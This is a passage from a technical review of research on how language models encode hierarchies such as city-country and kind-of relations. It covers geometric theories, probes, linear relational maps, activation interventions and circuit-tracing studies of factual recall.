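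The Gemma result is the more impressive of the two because Nava and Wyart fitted nothing to Gemma. They calculated the word2vec-style vectors from the same counts they had fitted the curve to, so that test mainly shows that a curve based on averages works for individual trees. However, shuffling words within a tree breaks up the small families at the bottom as well as the larger branches, so part of the match for Gemma could come from the small families alone.

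The match was much weaker in the middle layers of Gemma 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, though still stronger than in the controls. The input for these tests was a single word with no surrounding sentence, and Nava and Wyart didn't search for the best layer. The main axes of a hidden state may also reflect things other than word meaning, such as the model's prediction of the next token.

### Origin and use

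The near-right angles also appear in vectors that Nava and Wyart built from the fitted curve alone, without a language model. This adds little support for the tree theory in particular, because the test for these angles mostly detects similarity among words in a category. It does remove a reason to think that the right angles come from a need to change one category without disturbing others.

The theory also explains the similarity between sibling categories, which was better evidence that Gemma represents the upper levels of the hierarchy. In the seven-word tree, the vectors for "bird" and "fish" have a cosine similarity of $f(2)/f(0) = 0.08$, and averaging over many birds and many fish would raise it.

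Nava and Wyart conclude that the geometry need not reflect a mechanism specific to hierarchy, which seems right. At the end of the paper they go further and say that such organisation "may be useful for function, but is not driven by it". Their experiments don't show this. A structure's origin doesn't determine whether the model uses it, since a later layer can use the plant–animal axis just as well if the axis originated in word counts. Nava and Wyart did not intervene on the model to test whether a later layer does use it.

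They also did not vary the training text. One could train small models on text that describes invented creatures as animals but mentions them mostly alongside plants. If the vectors for these creatures ended up among those for plants, that would strongly support the theory. If they ended up among those for animals, the model would have learned something from the descriptions that simple co-occurrence counts don't capture.

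Some evidence suggests that co-occurrence counts don't explain everything. The count for "bird" and "animal" is the same in either order, so it can't alone show which category is broader. Cao and colleagues also trained their probe for pairs of nouns on static vectors from fastText, which learns in much the same way as word2vec. The probe got fewer kind-of pairs right in both orders with these vectors than with Llama 3.1 8B's hidden states. When the second noun was the broader category, the score above random vectors was 0.06 for fastText and 0.18 for Llama. On chains of two or more links, Llama averaged 0.15 above random vectors and fastText averaged 0.06 below them. Part of the difference may come from size, since Llama's vectors have 4,096 entries and fastText's have 300. Still, Llama seems to encode more about which category is broader than static word vectors do.

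### An earlier theory of coarse-to-fine learning

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018), in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, had already derived a coarse-to-fine order in a different setting. They studied a network that receives an item, such as a canary, and learns to output its properties, such as flying. The network has two layers of weights and no non-linear function, so its learning can be solved exactly.

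Suppose canaries, salmon, oaks and roses all grow, the animals move, the plants have roots, and each item has one property of its own. Each item then has three properties, two of which it shares with its sibling and one with each of the other two items. The number of shared properties falls with distance in the tree, just as co-occurrence does, so the axes follow the same pattern. The first axis is common to all four items, the second separates animals from plants, and the last two separate the siblings. Their strengths $s$ (singular values, in relative terms) are 2.6, 1.7, 1 and 1.

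Saxe and colleagues show that the time the network needs to learn an axis is

$$t \approx \frac{\tau}{s}\,\ln\frac{s}{\epsilon}$$

where $\tau$ sets the overall speed of learning and $\epsilon$ is the small strength with which every axis starts. Leaving aside the logarithm, this network would learn to tell animals from plants in about 60% of the time it needs to tell canaries from salmon. Each distinction also arrives fairly abruptly after a period of little change, which resembles some findings about how children learn categories.

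Unlike a language model, which learns from text, the network in this theory learns from labelled properties. Nava and Wyart's theory deals with text but describes only the finished vectors, not the order of learning. In *Emergence of Phonemic, Syntactic, and Semantic Representations in Artificial Neural Networks*, Orhan, Diego-Simón and colleagues (2026) looked for broad categories emerging before narrow ones during training but did not find this order.

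### Fitting a tree into space

The number of items in a tree grows too fast with depth for low-dimensional flat space to hold them all without distorting distances. A tree with two children per category and 20 levels below the top has about a million items at the bottom, each at least two links from the others. If a flat map showed every distance correctly, with one unit per link, circles of radius 1 around these items would not overlap. But all the circles would have to fit within 21 units of the top item, and a disc of radius 21 has room for at most 441 of them.

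Extra dimensions provide more room, but they don't make an exact fit possible. "Animal" is one link from "bird", "fish" and "mammal", which are two links from each other. In flat space, if two points are two units apart, a point one unit from both must be halfway between them. "Animal" would then be halfway between "bird" and "fish" and also halfway between "bird" and "mammal", which would put "fish" and "mammal" in the same place.

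This problem goes away if the *squared* distance represents the number of links and each link is a step of length one, at right angles to all the others. "Bird" and "fish" are then $\sqrt2$ apart, so their squared distance is 2. Any two items will have the correct squared distance, because the steps on the path between them are all perpendicular. Park and colleagues predict this arrangement, but without the condition that all steps are equally long. An exact fit needs one dimension per link, but a space with thousands of dimensions has room for a very large number of nearly perpendicular steps. A language model therefore needs curved space much less than a map with two or five dimensions would.

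Hyperbolic space has a lot of room even in few dimensions, because the circumference of a circle grows exponentially with its radius. At radius 20, a circle in the standard hyperbolic plane has a circumference of about 1.5 billion, compared with 126 in a flat plane. In 2017 Maximillian Nickel and Douwe Kiela used this property to place WordNet nouns inside a ball in which distances stretch towards the edge, so broad categories tend to end up near the centre and specific ones near the edge. They measured how highly a noun's true relatives ranked among its nearest neighbours. Their five-dimensional version had an average rank of 1.26 on WordNet's mammals, where 1 is perfect.

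Distance alone doesn't show which of two items is the parent. Anabalón, Garcés and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Meaning*, add a direction by borrowing the geometry of special relativity. Each noun has a position $\mathbf{x}$ and a time $t$, and noun $b$ can be above noun $a$ only if

$$t_a - t_b \ge \lVert\mathbf{x}_a-\mathbf{x}_b\rVert \quad\text{and}\quad t_a > t_b$$

Some nouns meet this condition without being above $a$. The parent of $a$ is the noun that meets the condition with the smallest value of $(t_a-t_b)^2-\lVert\mathbf{x}_a-\mathbf{x}_b\rVert^2$, and repeating this step from each parent gives the whole chain. The chains therefore satisfy both rules of a hierarchy. Two nouns can't each be above the other, because times get earlier at every step, and whatever is above a noun's parent is also above the noun. Anabalón and colleagues reduced WordNet to one chain per noun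 and reproduced every chain for 82,115 nouns with only three dimensions. Their initial fit was right for about 90% of nouns, and they repaired the errors until none remained. This is an efficient way to store a known hierarchy, but the result isn't evidence about links that the algorithm has not seen or about what language models learn.

### Models built to be hyperbolic

Some researchers train language models to have this kind of geometry. In *Language models as hierarchy encoders* (2024), He, Yuan, Chen and Horrocks used pairs of categories from existing hierarchies to retrain models that turn text into vectors. The training places the vectors in a hyperbolic ball, pulling related categories together and pushing unrelated ones apart. It also moves each parent closer to the centre than its children, so a vector's distance from the centre indicates how specific its category is. *Hierarchical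 Mamba Meets Hyperbolic Geometry* (2025) applies hyperbolic geometry to Mamba, an alternative to the transformer design.

Such a model can help sort new terms into a catalogue because it can produce a vector for a category whose name wasn't in its training data. But its geometry reflects the training objective its designers chose, so even if it represents depth well, a model trained only to predict text may not.

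### Curvature found in ordinary models

Several studies have looked for similar geometry in models not designed to have it. *The structure of the token space for large language models* (2024) reports negative curvature, the kind found in hyperbolic space, in the token vectors of GPT-2, Llemma 7B and Mistral 7B. The survey *Hyperbolic Large Language Models* (2025) cites a finding that common, abstract tokens lie near the centre of the space and rare, specific ones lie further out. This pattern could reflect depth in a hierarchy or word frequency, since broad words tend to be more common than narrow ones.

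The survey also cites low values, between 0.08 and 0.12, on a test of how tree-like a set of distances is. The test takes four points and splits them into two pairs in each of the three possible ways. For each way, it adds up the distances within the pairs. If the three sums are $s_1 \le s_2 \le s_3$, then

$$\delta = \tfrac12\,(s_3 - s_2)$$

The two largest sums are always equal in a tree, so $\delta$ is 0. Researchers usually divide $\delta$ by the largest distance between any two points so they can compare models of different sizes.

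A low score is weak evidence of a hierarchy, because points that are all equally far apart also score 0. They fit a tree in which every point connects directly to a single centre. Random vectors with thousands of entries are almost equally far apart. With 2,048 independent random entries each, they would average less than 0.01 on this test, so they would look more tree-like than the models.

*A Hyperbolicity Atlas of Large Language Model Hidden States* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applies the test to the layers of ten ordinary models and reports that final layers are more tree-like than middle ones in every model and on every dataset. This result is hard to interpret. Many of the middle-layer scores are around 0.995, but the formula in the paper can't exceed 0.5 for any set of distances, so the scores must measure something else. The paper also compares the tokens within a prompt, such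 as a maths problem or a piece of code, and a tree among those tokens would not be a tree of categories.

### Probes of tree distance

A more direct approach is to test whether distances between hidden states match distances in WordNet. Orhan and colleagues trained a linear probe $B$ that reduces each hidden state to 200 numbers. They chose $B$ so that the squared distance between two nouns would be as close as possible to the number of links between them:

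$$\lVert B\mathbf{h}_i - B\mathbf{h}_j\rVert^2 \approx \mathrm{dist}(i,j)$$

They tested the probe on nouns it had not been trained on, scoring how well the ranking of its distances matched the ranking in WordNet, with 1 as a perfect match. The best layer of Llama 2 13B scored 0.41, and the best layer of Pythia 1.4B, a smaller open model, scored 0.29. The same method recovered the grammatical structure of sentences much better, scoring 0.82 for the Llama model. When Orhan and colleagues reduced Pythia's hidden states to two numbers instead of 200, the largest groups of mammals were in sensible places but the individual links were not.

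Some of the match may come from spelling. For example, "dog" and "hunting dog" are close in WordNet and share a word. Orhan and colleagues noticed this because models trained on recordings of music and environmental sounds scored about as well as models trained on English speech, at around 0.1. The text models scored much higher, but their inputs also included names with shared words.

However, the number of links between two nouns in WordNet is a crude target for a probe. WordNet has many levels in some areas and few in others, and an exact distance between "dog" and "river" would be of little use to a model. A different probe that only had to place linked nouns closer together than unlinked ones recovered more of the hierarchy.

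Earlier probes of BERT had seemed more successful. In 2021 Tomasz Limisiewicz and David Mareček predicted both a word's depth in WordNet and its distance from other words, using only about twenty dimensions. Cao and colleagues point out that the words in each pair in that study came from the same sentence, so BERT could use the surrounding words to relate them. *Inspecting the concept knowledge graph encoded by modern language models* (2021) used a probe to estimate the probability of a kind-of link between each pair of concepts, then an algorithm to find the tree that best fitted the estimates. The algorithm always produces a tree, even if the model's vectors don't form one, so the test is how closely that tree matches WordNet.

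Orhan and colleagues found the best match in the middle layers, where Nava and Wyart found little. The two results are compatible because Nava and Wyart looked at the largest axes of the hidden states, while Orhan and colleagues trained a probe to find the 200 most useful dimensions. Category information could well occupy a modest part of a hidden state that a trained probe can find but the largest axes don't show.

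## Linear maps from a thing to what contains it

A probe can show that a hidden state carries information about categories, but not how the model gets from a child to its parent. Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, looked for a simple description of that step. When a model continues "Osaka is located in the country of" with "Japan", the middle-layer hidden state at "Osaka", $\mathbf{s}$, affects the final hidden state at the last position, $\mathbf{o}$, through a long non-linear calculation. They asked whether a single matrix and offset could stand in for that calculation, for one relation at a time:

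$$\mathbf{o} \approx W\mathbf{s} + \mathbf{b}$$

They computed $W$ from the model's derivatives rather than training it to give the right answers. The derivatives measure how much each entry of $\mathbf{o}$ changes when an entry of $\mathbf{s}$ changes slightly. For a single example with hidden states $\mathbf{s}_0$ and $\mathbf{o}_0$, the offset $\mathbf{b}$ is $\mathbf{o}_0 - W\mathbf{s}_0$. The researchers averaged $W$ and $\mathbf{b}$ over eight examples. The derivatives were too small to account for how far the output moves from one subject to another, so the researchers also multiplied $W$ by a constant (2.25 for GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion weights).

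They then checked whether the approximation chose the same next token as the full model for new subjects. For almost half of the 47 relations they tried, it did so more than 60% of the time. An offset without a matrix, as in the difference-vector idea, did worse.

The method failed on company chief executives. GPT-J correctly named the chief executives of 69 companies, but no linear approximation matched its answers more than 6% of the time. The clearest failures were relations whose answers are names of people or companies, and Hernandez and colleagues suggest that there may be too many such names for a model to encode linearly at one layer.

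### Which relations are linear

Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, repeated the test on OLMo-3-7B, a newer open model. They also measured which words a hidden state favours when the prompt doesn't mention a container. They took the derivatives under a neutral prompt, "Osaka is known for", and recorded where the correct container ranked among all tokens in the vocabulary.

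| Relation | Answers the map reproduces | Subjects per answer | Median rank under the neutral prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landmark → continent | 92% | 189 | about 270 |
| City → country | 89% | 1.3 | about 3 |
| Landmark → country | 80% | 9.2 | about 50 |
| Star → constellation | 47% | 11.7 | about 3,200 |
| Person → father | 7% | 1.0 | about 5,100 |
| Company → chief executive | 5% | 1.0 | about 32,000 |

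Across 28 relations, the ranking under the neutral prompt correlated at 0.74 with the success of the linear map. In six other models, the correlation was between 0.43 and 0.69. Rohweder and colleagues conclude that linearity depends largely on what the subject's hidden state already contains, and less on the relation. They also let the model write freely about cities and people. It mentioned a city's country 96% of the time and a person's father 11% of the time.

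So the map from cities to countries may work well mainly because the country is one of the first things the model would mention about a city. This loosely fits the co-occurrence account in the previous section. The map's success had a correlation of 0.46 with the number of training documents that mention both subject and answer, and a slightly stronger one, 0.57, with the frequency of the answer alone.

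Continents fit this pattern less well. They rank far lower than countries under the neutral prompt, but the map reproduces them more often, probably because there are few possible answers. High scores near the top of a hierarchy are therefore less impressive than they look.

### Running the map backwards

If a matrix maps cities to countries, its inverse should map a country back to something like a typical city in it. Hernandez and colleagues used this inverse to edit hidden states, and *Identifying Linear Relational Concepts in Large Language Models* (Chanin, Hunter and Camburu, 2023) used it to build concept vectors.

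An exact inverse works badly. Any matrix can be written as $W = U\Sigma V^\top$, where $\Sigma$ holds the strengths (singular values) with which $W$ passes on different directions. Inverting the matrix means dividing by these strengths, so a direction with strength 0.01 comes back multiplied by 100, along with any noise in it. The usual remedy is to keep only the $k$ strongest directions:

$$W^\dagger = V_k\,\Sigma_k^{-1}\,U_k^\top$$

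On Llama 2 7B, Chanin and colleagues identified the right answer from the subject's hidden state 81% of the time and changed the model's answer as intended 78% of the time. A support vector machine (SVM), a standard linear classifier, scored 73% and 69%. Every answer in their test also appeared in the training examples.

Sakata and colleagues apply the method to hierarchies. They fit one map for each level of each tree, so cities to countries, countries to regions and regions to continents all have their own $W_r$ and $\mathbf{b}_r$. Each map comes from only eight examples. For Llama 3.1 8B, they take the child's hidden state from layer 12 and the parent's from layer 21, averaging over the tokens of the parent's name. Let $\bar{\mathbf{o}}_{\text{Japan}}$ be the average of these parent states over the examples whose answer is Japan. The concept vector for "part of Japan" is then

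$$\mathbf{v}_{\text{Japan}} = \frac{W_r^\dagger(\bar{\mathbf{o}}_{\text{Japan}} - \mathbf{b}_r)}{\lVert W_r^\dagger(\bar{\mathbf{o}}_{\text{Japan}} - \mathbf{b}_r)\rVert}$$

To decode a city's country, they choose the country whose vector has the largest inner product with the city's hidden state.

The tests for places use Asia and Africa, which played no part in fitting the maps. The vector for Japan comes from the hidden state at the word "Japan", which a map fitted to other continents carries back to the layer where the model represents cities. If the vector picks out Japanese cities, then much the same matrix links cities to countries on different continents. (The language model itself did see Asia in training, so this is generalisation by the map, not by the model.)

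The table gives the results for Llama 3.1 8B. "Average" means the concept vector is the mean hidden state of a parent's children.

| Domain | Decoding: average | SVM | Map | Interventions: average | SVM | Map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places | 0.41 | 0.55 | 0.68 | 0.42 | 0.58 | 0.67 |
| Research topics | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.52 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| People | 0.47 | 0.63 | 0.89 | 0.10 | 0.32 | 0.65 |
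| Organisations | 0.35 | 0.72 | 0.93 | 0.07 | 0.35 | 0.57 |
| Organisms | 0.44 | 0.55 | 0.72 | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.57 |

The map does best in every domain, for both decoding and interventions, even though the SVM trained on some examples from the test branches. The margin may be slightly inflated, because Sakata and colleagues chose the layers and the rank $k$ using the same two scores they report. The scores also average over levels, and the upper levels have only a few possible parents.

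All of these scores measure single links, which is a more important limit for the question of structure. Each example pairs a child with its direct parent, so Asia appears only as the parent of regions such as Eastern Asia, and no example tests whether the hidden state at "Osaka" encodes Asia. In one published example, the method wrongly puts the Chinese city of Leping in India but still gets Eastern Asia and Asia right at the next two levels, presumably because each link starts from the correct child. A model that stored every link as a separate fact could score just as well if it stored the facts in a linear form.

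### Moving Silvassa to Japan

Silvassa is a city in western India. Sakata and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B five worked examples, then the name "Silvassa" and a list of possible parents, and the model chose India. To move the city to Japan, they edited the hidden state at the last token of its name, at every layer:

$$\mathbf{h}^{(\ell)} \leftarrow \mathbf{h}^{(\ell)} + \beta\,\lVert\mathbf{h}^{(\ell)}\rVert\,(\mathbf{v}_{\text{Japan}} - \mathbf{v}_{\text{India}})$$

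The constant $\beta$ sets the size of the edit relative to the length of the hidden state. Editing every layer matters because attention at later positions could otherwise pick up the original city from an unedited layer. After the edit, the model answered Japan. The same procedure changed the model's answer for Hank Aaron's sport from baseball to soccer, but it failed to change the answer for LeBron James to tennis.

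An intervention counts as successful if the new parent becomes more likely than the old one, even if some third answer is more likely than both. This standard is fairly lenient, because an edit that only erased all information about Silvassa might leave India and Japan about equally likely, and so succeed about half the time. Sakata and colleagues did not try random directions, which would have been the natural check, but the simple averages are a rough substitute. Outside geography, edits using them succeeded only 5–18% of the time, so an edit in a poorly chosen direction usually fails.

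The edit shows that the vectors affect the model's choice of country. The researchers also did not test whether the edited model treats Silvassa as a Japanese city in other respects, for example by asking which region the city is in or what currency people use there.

One vector per country is probably an approximation. Hu, Niu and Varma (2026), in *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, measured how a word's hidden state moves when the surrounding prompt changes, for instance from a neutral sentence to one about the word's typical situation. Each word moved in its own direction, and the most common direction accounted for only 7–15% of the variation. They didn't study containment, but if cities behave similarly, the same vector will work better for some than for others.

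### Qwen3 14B and the wording of the prompt

The largest model that Sakata and colleagues tested, Qwen3 14B, had decoding scores similar to the other models' but did badly on interventions. On organisms, for example, decoding was right about 80% of the time, but interventions worked only 12% of the time. The researchers suggest that whatever drives this model's answers may not be linearly encoded.

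A result in their appendix casts doubt on this. When they repeated the experiments with plain sentences ("Silvassa is part of") instead of a list of options, the scores for Qwen3 14B rose in every domain.

| Interventions on Qwen3 14B | Places | Topics | People | Organisations | Organisms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map, options listed | 0.53 | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.58 | 0.12 |
| Map, plain sentence | 0.71 | 0.38 | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.47 |
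| Average, plain sentence | 0.79 | 0.28 | 0.68 | 0.55 | 0.54 |

With plain sentences, adding and subtracting simple averages moves 79% of places, which suggests that the model has a usable linear code for countries. The averages also work better than the fitted map on places and organisms. So the prompt seems to contribute a lot to the low scores. A list of options may let the model compare the child with each option in a way that the edit disturbs less, though nobody has tested this.

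Llama 3.1 8B's intervention scores also improved with plain sentences, ranging from 0.57 to 0.92, compared with 0.35 to 0.67 in the main results. The main results are probably a low estimate for that model.

### How many dimensions

Decoding and intervention scores both peak when the inverse keeps about 150 to 250 directions. Hidden states have 3,000 to 5,000 dimensions, so Sakata and colleagues conclude that hierarchical information occupies a fairly small subspace.

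The range of 150 to 250 directions depends partly on the method. With too few directions the inverse loses information, and with too many it amplifies noise, so edits would work best at some intermediate number even if the information were more widely spread. In GPT-J, Hernandez and colleagues found that their forward map, which involves no division by small numbers, kept its accuracy as they raised the rank, while edits through the inverse got worse beyond a rank of 256. The range therefore measures how many directions the inverse can use reliably, which may differ from how many the model uses.

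### Why decoding transfers and interventions do not

Sakata and colleagues also fitted a map in one domain and tested it in another. If models had a single format for hierarchies, a map fitted to people and their occupations should also work for cities and their countries. Decoding with these transferred maps stays fairly accurate for many pairs of domains, but interventions with them mostly fail, and for some pairs they almost never work.

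The two results can both hold because decoding only has to rank the right parent first. Suppose that later layers read the choice between India and Japan along a direction $\mathbf{u}$, and that a difference vector from the right domain lies almost entirely along $\mathbf{u}$. A vector of the same length from the wrong domain might have only a tenth of its length along $\mathbf{u}$, with the rest in directions in which cities hardly differ. Its inner product with a Japanese city's hidden state will still be larger than with an Indian city's, so decoding works. Adding the vector to a hidden state, however, moves it only about a tenth as far along $\mathbf{u}$ as the right-domain vector would.

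Successful decoding in a new domain may not require a fitted map. A map fitted to occupations has no stored vector for Japan, so the researchers presumably ran it backwards on the hidden state at the word "Japan". The hidden states at "Osaka" and "Japan" may already be similar because the words share a topic. If so, any map that roughly preserves similarity would rank Japan above Peru for Osaka. A baseline that used the hidden state at "Japan" directly as the concept vector would test this, but neither baseline in the study does so.

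Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues (2025) got a different result from a stricter test of transfer. In *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models*, they fitted linear maps to 79 relations in GPT-J and applied each map to the subjects of all the other relations. Maps transferred well within groups of relations that share a kind of answer, such as the group that includes both city to country and person's name to country of birth. The score was zero between groups with nothing in common. They infer that the maps extract broad properties, such as "country", rather than specific relations.

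Given that finding, we would expect a map to fail when it is moved from occupations to countries, but Sakata and colleagues found that decoding still works after such moves. The results probably differ because of the scoring. Christ and colleagues required the right token out of the whole vocabulary, while Sakata and colleagues required only the right choice among candidate parents, with help from the parents' own hidden states. So I take the decoding result across domains as weak evidence for a shared format.

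Some maps between levels only copy part of the input. In the same study, the map from a species to its genus was in this group, because a species' scientific name begins with its genus. A high score on that map therefore isn't evidence that the model represents biological classification.

### Separate subspaces

To see why interventions stay within their domain, Sakata and colleagues compared the directions that each map reads from the child's hidden state. If the columns of $V_A$ and $V_B$ are the $r$ strongest such directions for two maps, the overlap is

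$$\frac{1}{r}\,\lVert V_A^\top V_B\rVert_F^2$$

The overlap is 1 if the two maps read the same subspace. For two random $r$-dimensional subspaces, it averages $r$ divided by the length of the hidden state, or about 0.04 for $r = 160$ in Llama 3.1 8B. The overlap was consistently lower between domains than within them, which resembles the class-specific directions for parts of vehicles and birds.

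However, separate subspaces are not surprising and have little to do with hierarchy. The hidden state at "Lionel Messi" has to encode both his occupation and his country, and if the model used the same directions for both, changing one would disturb the other. Two non-hierarchical relations, such as the instrument a person plays and the language they speak, might well overlap just as little. The comparison also confounds domain with relation, because only the places form a containment hierarchy and the other four trees use the kind-of relation.

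### What "similar structure" can mean

Despite the separate subspaces, Sakata and colleagues conclude that hierarchies have a similar structure in every domain. They compare the shapes formed by each domain's concept vectors, without matching individual items across domains. The method places a ball around each vector, grows all the balls at the same rate, and records the radii at which groups of balls merge and at which rings of balls enclose a hole and later fill it. A standard measure, the Wasserstein distance, then gives the least change needed to turn one domain's record into another's.

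For Llama 3.1 8B, the average distance was 1.88 between two hierarchical domains and 4.87 between a hierarchical domain and nouns from ordinary text, such as film reviews and programming questions.

The two kinds of vector differ in more than hierarchy, and some or all of the apparently large gap between them could come from their lengths. The concept vectors have passed through an inverse map and have length one, so no two of them can be more than 2 apart. The vectors for the ordinary nouns are hidden states taken directly from the model, and Sakata and colleagues don't describe rescaling them. The method is sensitive to size, so it would count two copies of the same tree as different if one were three times as large as the other. A fairer comparison would put a non-hierarchical relation, such as people and their instruments, through the same steps.

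The trees also resemble each other by design. Each has 4 to 6 categories at the first level below the top, 21 to 87 at the second and 219 to 461 at the third. The method doesn't use labels, so it can't show whether a vector lies near its own parent or another vector's.

The study's plots are a second kind of evidence. Vectors from the same branch cluster together, and within a branch, vectors for different depths separate. The clustering seems to be a real feature of the model, as one would expect if related places have similar vectors. The separation by depth is harder to interpret because each depth has its own map, and applying different matrices and offsets could separate the vectors even if the model's hidden states contained no information about depth.

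"Similar structure" means at most that each domain's vectors form clusters with roughly similar spacing, in different parts of the space. It can't mean a common direction for "is contained in", or a common code that later layers use, since interventions would then transfer between domains. A better test would be to find a rotation that aligns some parents in one domain with parents at the same depth in another, apply it to the remaining vectors, and see whether interventions with the rotated vectors work.

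### Only what the model already knows

Before any of these experiments, Sakata and colleagues removed every link that the model got wrong in a multiple-choice test. This is sensible, because if a model hasn't learned which country a city is in, there is no encoding of that fact to find. But the scores then describe how the model encodes the links it has learned, not how much of a hierarchy it represents.

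The filter removed very different shares of different trees. For Llama 3.1 8B, it kept 25,037 of 27,971 cities (90%) but only 1,959 of 4,464 research topics (44%). It also kept some items that the model answered correctly by chance. With five options, as in the published prompt, a model that could reliably answer 30% of the topics and chose at random on the rest would get 44% right, and about a third of its correct answers would be luck. By the same calculation, luck would account for about 3% of correct answers for cities. This may partly explain why research topics have the lowest scores in the main results.

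A filter like this also hides what the linear map does with unfamiliar things. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations*, invented subjects for 15 relations and asked four models about them. One model placed the invented "Tedoso Hall" in the United States and the invented star "Bolo-03459" in the constellation Scorpius. The more linear the relation, the more often the models made up an answer instead of declining, with correlations between 0.58 and 0.84. Lu and colleagues didn't intervene on the models, so linearity may not be the cause. But the result suggests that a linear map can supply a plausible container for almost anything, whether or not the model has learned the fact.

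Training a probe to predict the model's answers instead of the correct ones avoids the filter. *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models* (Valer, Gresele and colleagues, 2026) trains a linear probe on the hidden state of a sentence to match the probabilities the model gives when a question about that sentence is added. Llama 3.1 8B was poor at distinguishing subjective statements from objective ones, but a probe on its middle layers could roughly reproduce its wrong answers. The paper's other tests covered tense, truthfulness and language, but not containment. Applied to cities, the method could show whether a model that wrongly places Leping in India encodes that error the same way it encodes a correct link.

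### Membership

Of the five trees, those of people and organisations both use the kind-of relation, although they sound as if they concern membership. The tree of people classifies them by occupation, so Babe Ruth is a baseball player and a baseball player is an athlete. The tree of organisations classifies them by type of company, so Toyota is an automotive company. Neither tree includes the team Babe Ruth played for or the people who work at Toyota.

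There is little direct evidence on membership. The 47 relations that Hernandez and colleagues assembled include people's universities and the bands that singers lead, but no employers or sports teams. In OLMo-3-7B, the linear map reproduced 59% of the model's answers about universities. Only the first token had to match, and for 54 of the 91 people the model's answer began with "University", so the map could often match it without identifying the institution. For bands the figure was 86%, from fewer than ten test cases. Hernandez and colleagues also report one edit to a membership relation, after which GPT-J identified Chris Martin as the lead singer of the Foo Fighters instead of Coldplay.

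The sample of stars and constellations is larger, with 362 stars, and a star arguably belongs to a constellation as a tree belongs to a forest. The map reproduced 47% of those answers. But star names can be ambiguous. Under the neutral prompt, "rho01 Cnc", a star in the constellation Cancer, mainly brought up machining and manufacturing, because "CNC" also stands for computer-controlled machine tools.

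The failure of a linear map from companies to their chief executives doesn't show whether a map from people to their employers would work. The first map goes from organisation to person, and each company has a different answer. Mapping people to employers should be easier because many people share an employer. But an employer is often not the first thing a model would output about a person, and for most people the training data will contain little text that names both.

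## Looking up a container step by step

A linear map can reproduce a model's answer to "Osaka is in the country of" without describing how the model reaches it. Information about Osaka has to travel from the city's name to the last token of the prompt. In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) traced the route such information takes by switching off parts of the calculation. They studied GPT-J and a version of GPT-2 with 1.5 billion weights, testing each on about 1,200 prompts that it completed correctly, such as "Beats Music is owned by".

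On their account, early feed-forward layers add many facts about the subject to the hidden state at the subject's last token. Information about the relation ("the country of") then reaches the last token of the prompt. In the upper layers, attention uses the relation to extract the requested fact from the subject's hidden state.

### Evidence from switching parts off

To see what a hidden state contained, the researchers used it to score every token in the vocabulary, as if it were the final hidden state, and took the 50 highest-scoring tokens. They then measured what share of these tokens also occurred in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. At the subject's last token, the share rose through the layers to nearly 50%. For the average of the subject's starting vectors, it was 4% in GPT-2 and 12% in GPT-J. The top tokens for Sukarno, the first president of Indonesia, included "Indonesia"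 and "Jakarta", but also "Thailand" and "Bangkok".

When Geva and colleagues removed what the feed-forward layers add to this hidden state in ten consecutive early layers of GPT-2, the share fell by about 88%. Removing what attention adds reduced it by less than 30%.

They also stopped the last token of the prompt from attending to the subject, a few layers at a time. In the middle and upper layers, this cut the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the rest of the prompt cut it by 35–45%, but at earlier layers, so the relation seems to reach the last token before the fact does.

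For 68% of the prompts in GPT-2, attention in at least one layer added a vector to the last token that favoured the model's eventual answer over every other token. The feed-forward layers did this for 31%. Before attention extracted it, the answer ranked only about 1,000th on average among the 50,000 tokens that the subject's hidden state could favour, so attention does more than copy the subject's strongest association. Each attention layer has several heads, which work in parallel and have their own weights. In 30% of the cases where attention extracted the answer in GPT-2, and 39% in GPT-J, a single head had weights that linked the subject to the answer, so some of the fact may be stored in attention itself.

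The account leaves out the roughly one-third of prompts for which no attention layer ranked the answer first. Scoring the vocabulary with a middle-layer hidden state is only an approximation, and blocking attention at some layers doesn't remove information that has already moved. Attention and feed-forward layers may also divide the work differently in other models. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) reports that early feed-forward layers play a key role in GPT-type models, while Qwen-type models rely more on attention.

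Enrichment happens before the model has processed the question, so the early layers may add both Japan and Asia to the hidden state at "Osaka". Attention could then extract Asia without using Japan.

### Dallas, Texas and Austin

Some questions state two links and leave out the item between them. Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues studied prompts of this kind, such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* (2024). They tested whether "the singer of 'Superstition'" made a model recall Stevie Wonder internally, and whether the model used what it knew about his mother. They treated the two together as a sign of two-step reasoning.

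In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) changed the bridge entity itself. They studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". Individual neurons are hard to interpret, so the researchers trained a substitute for the feed-forward layers with 30 million features, most of them inactive on any one prompt. They labelled the active features by looking at other texts that activate them, grouped related ones by hand, and calculated how much each group contributed to the others.

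In the resulting diagram, features for Dallas activate features for Texas. Features for the word "capital" activate features that favour naming a capital, and these combine with the Texas features to favour "Austin". Because the diagram describes the substitute model, the researchers tested it by changing the same features in the real one.

| Change | Effect |
|---|---|
| Suppress the Dallas features | The Texas features weaken, and the model names other state capitals |
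| Suppress the "capital" features | The features for naming a capital weaken, but the Texas features hardly change |
| Suppress the features for naming a capital | The model gives an answer that isn't a capital |
| Replace the Texas features with California features | The model answers "Sacramento" |

The California features came from the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas". The researchers could also insert features for places that aren't US states, but sometimes had to insert them more strongly. *Automated Circuit Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) also compares Dallas and Oakland prompts, and reports that 64% of early-layer features transfer when the places change, while later features that favour a particular answer are more specialised.

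The swap is good evidence that the model uses Texas, but Lindsey and colleagues also found a direct path by which the Dallas features favour "Austin" without going through Texas. They conclude that two-step reasoning and a shortcut coexist in the model.

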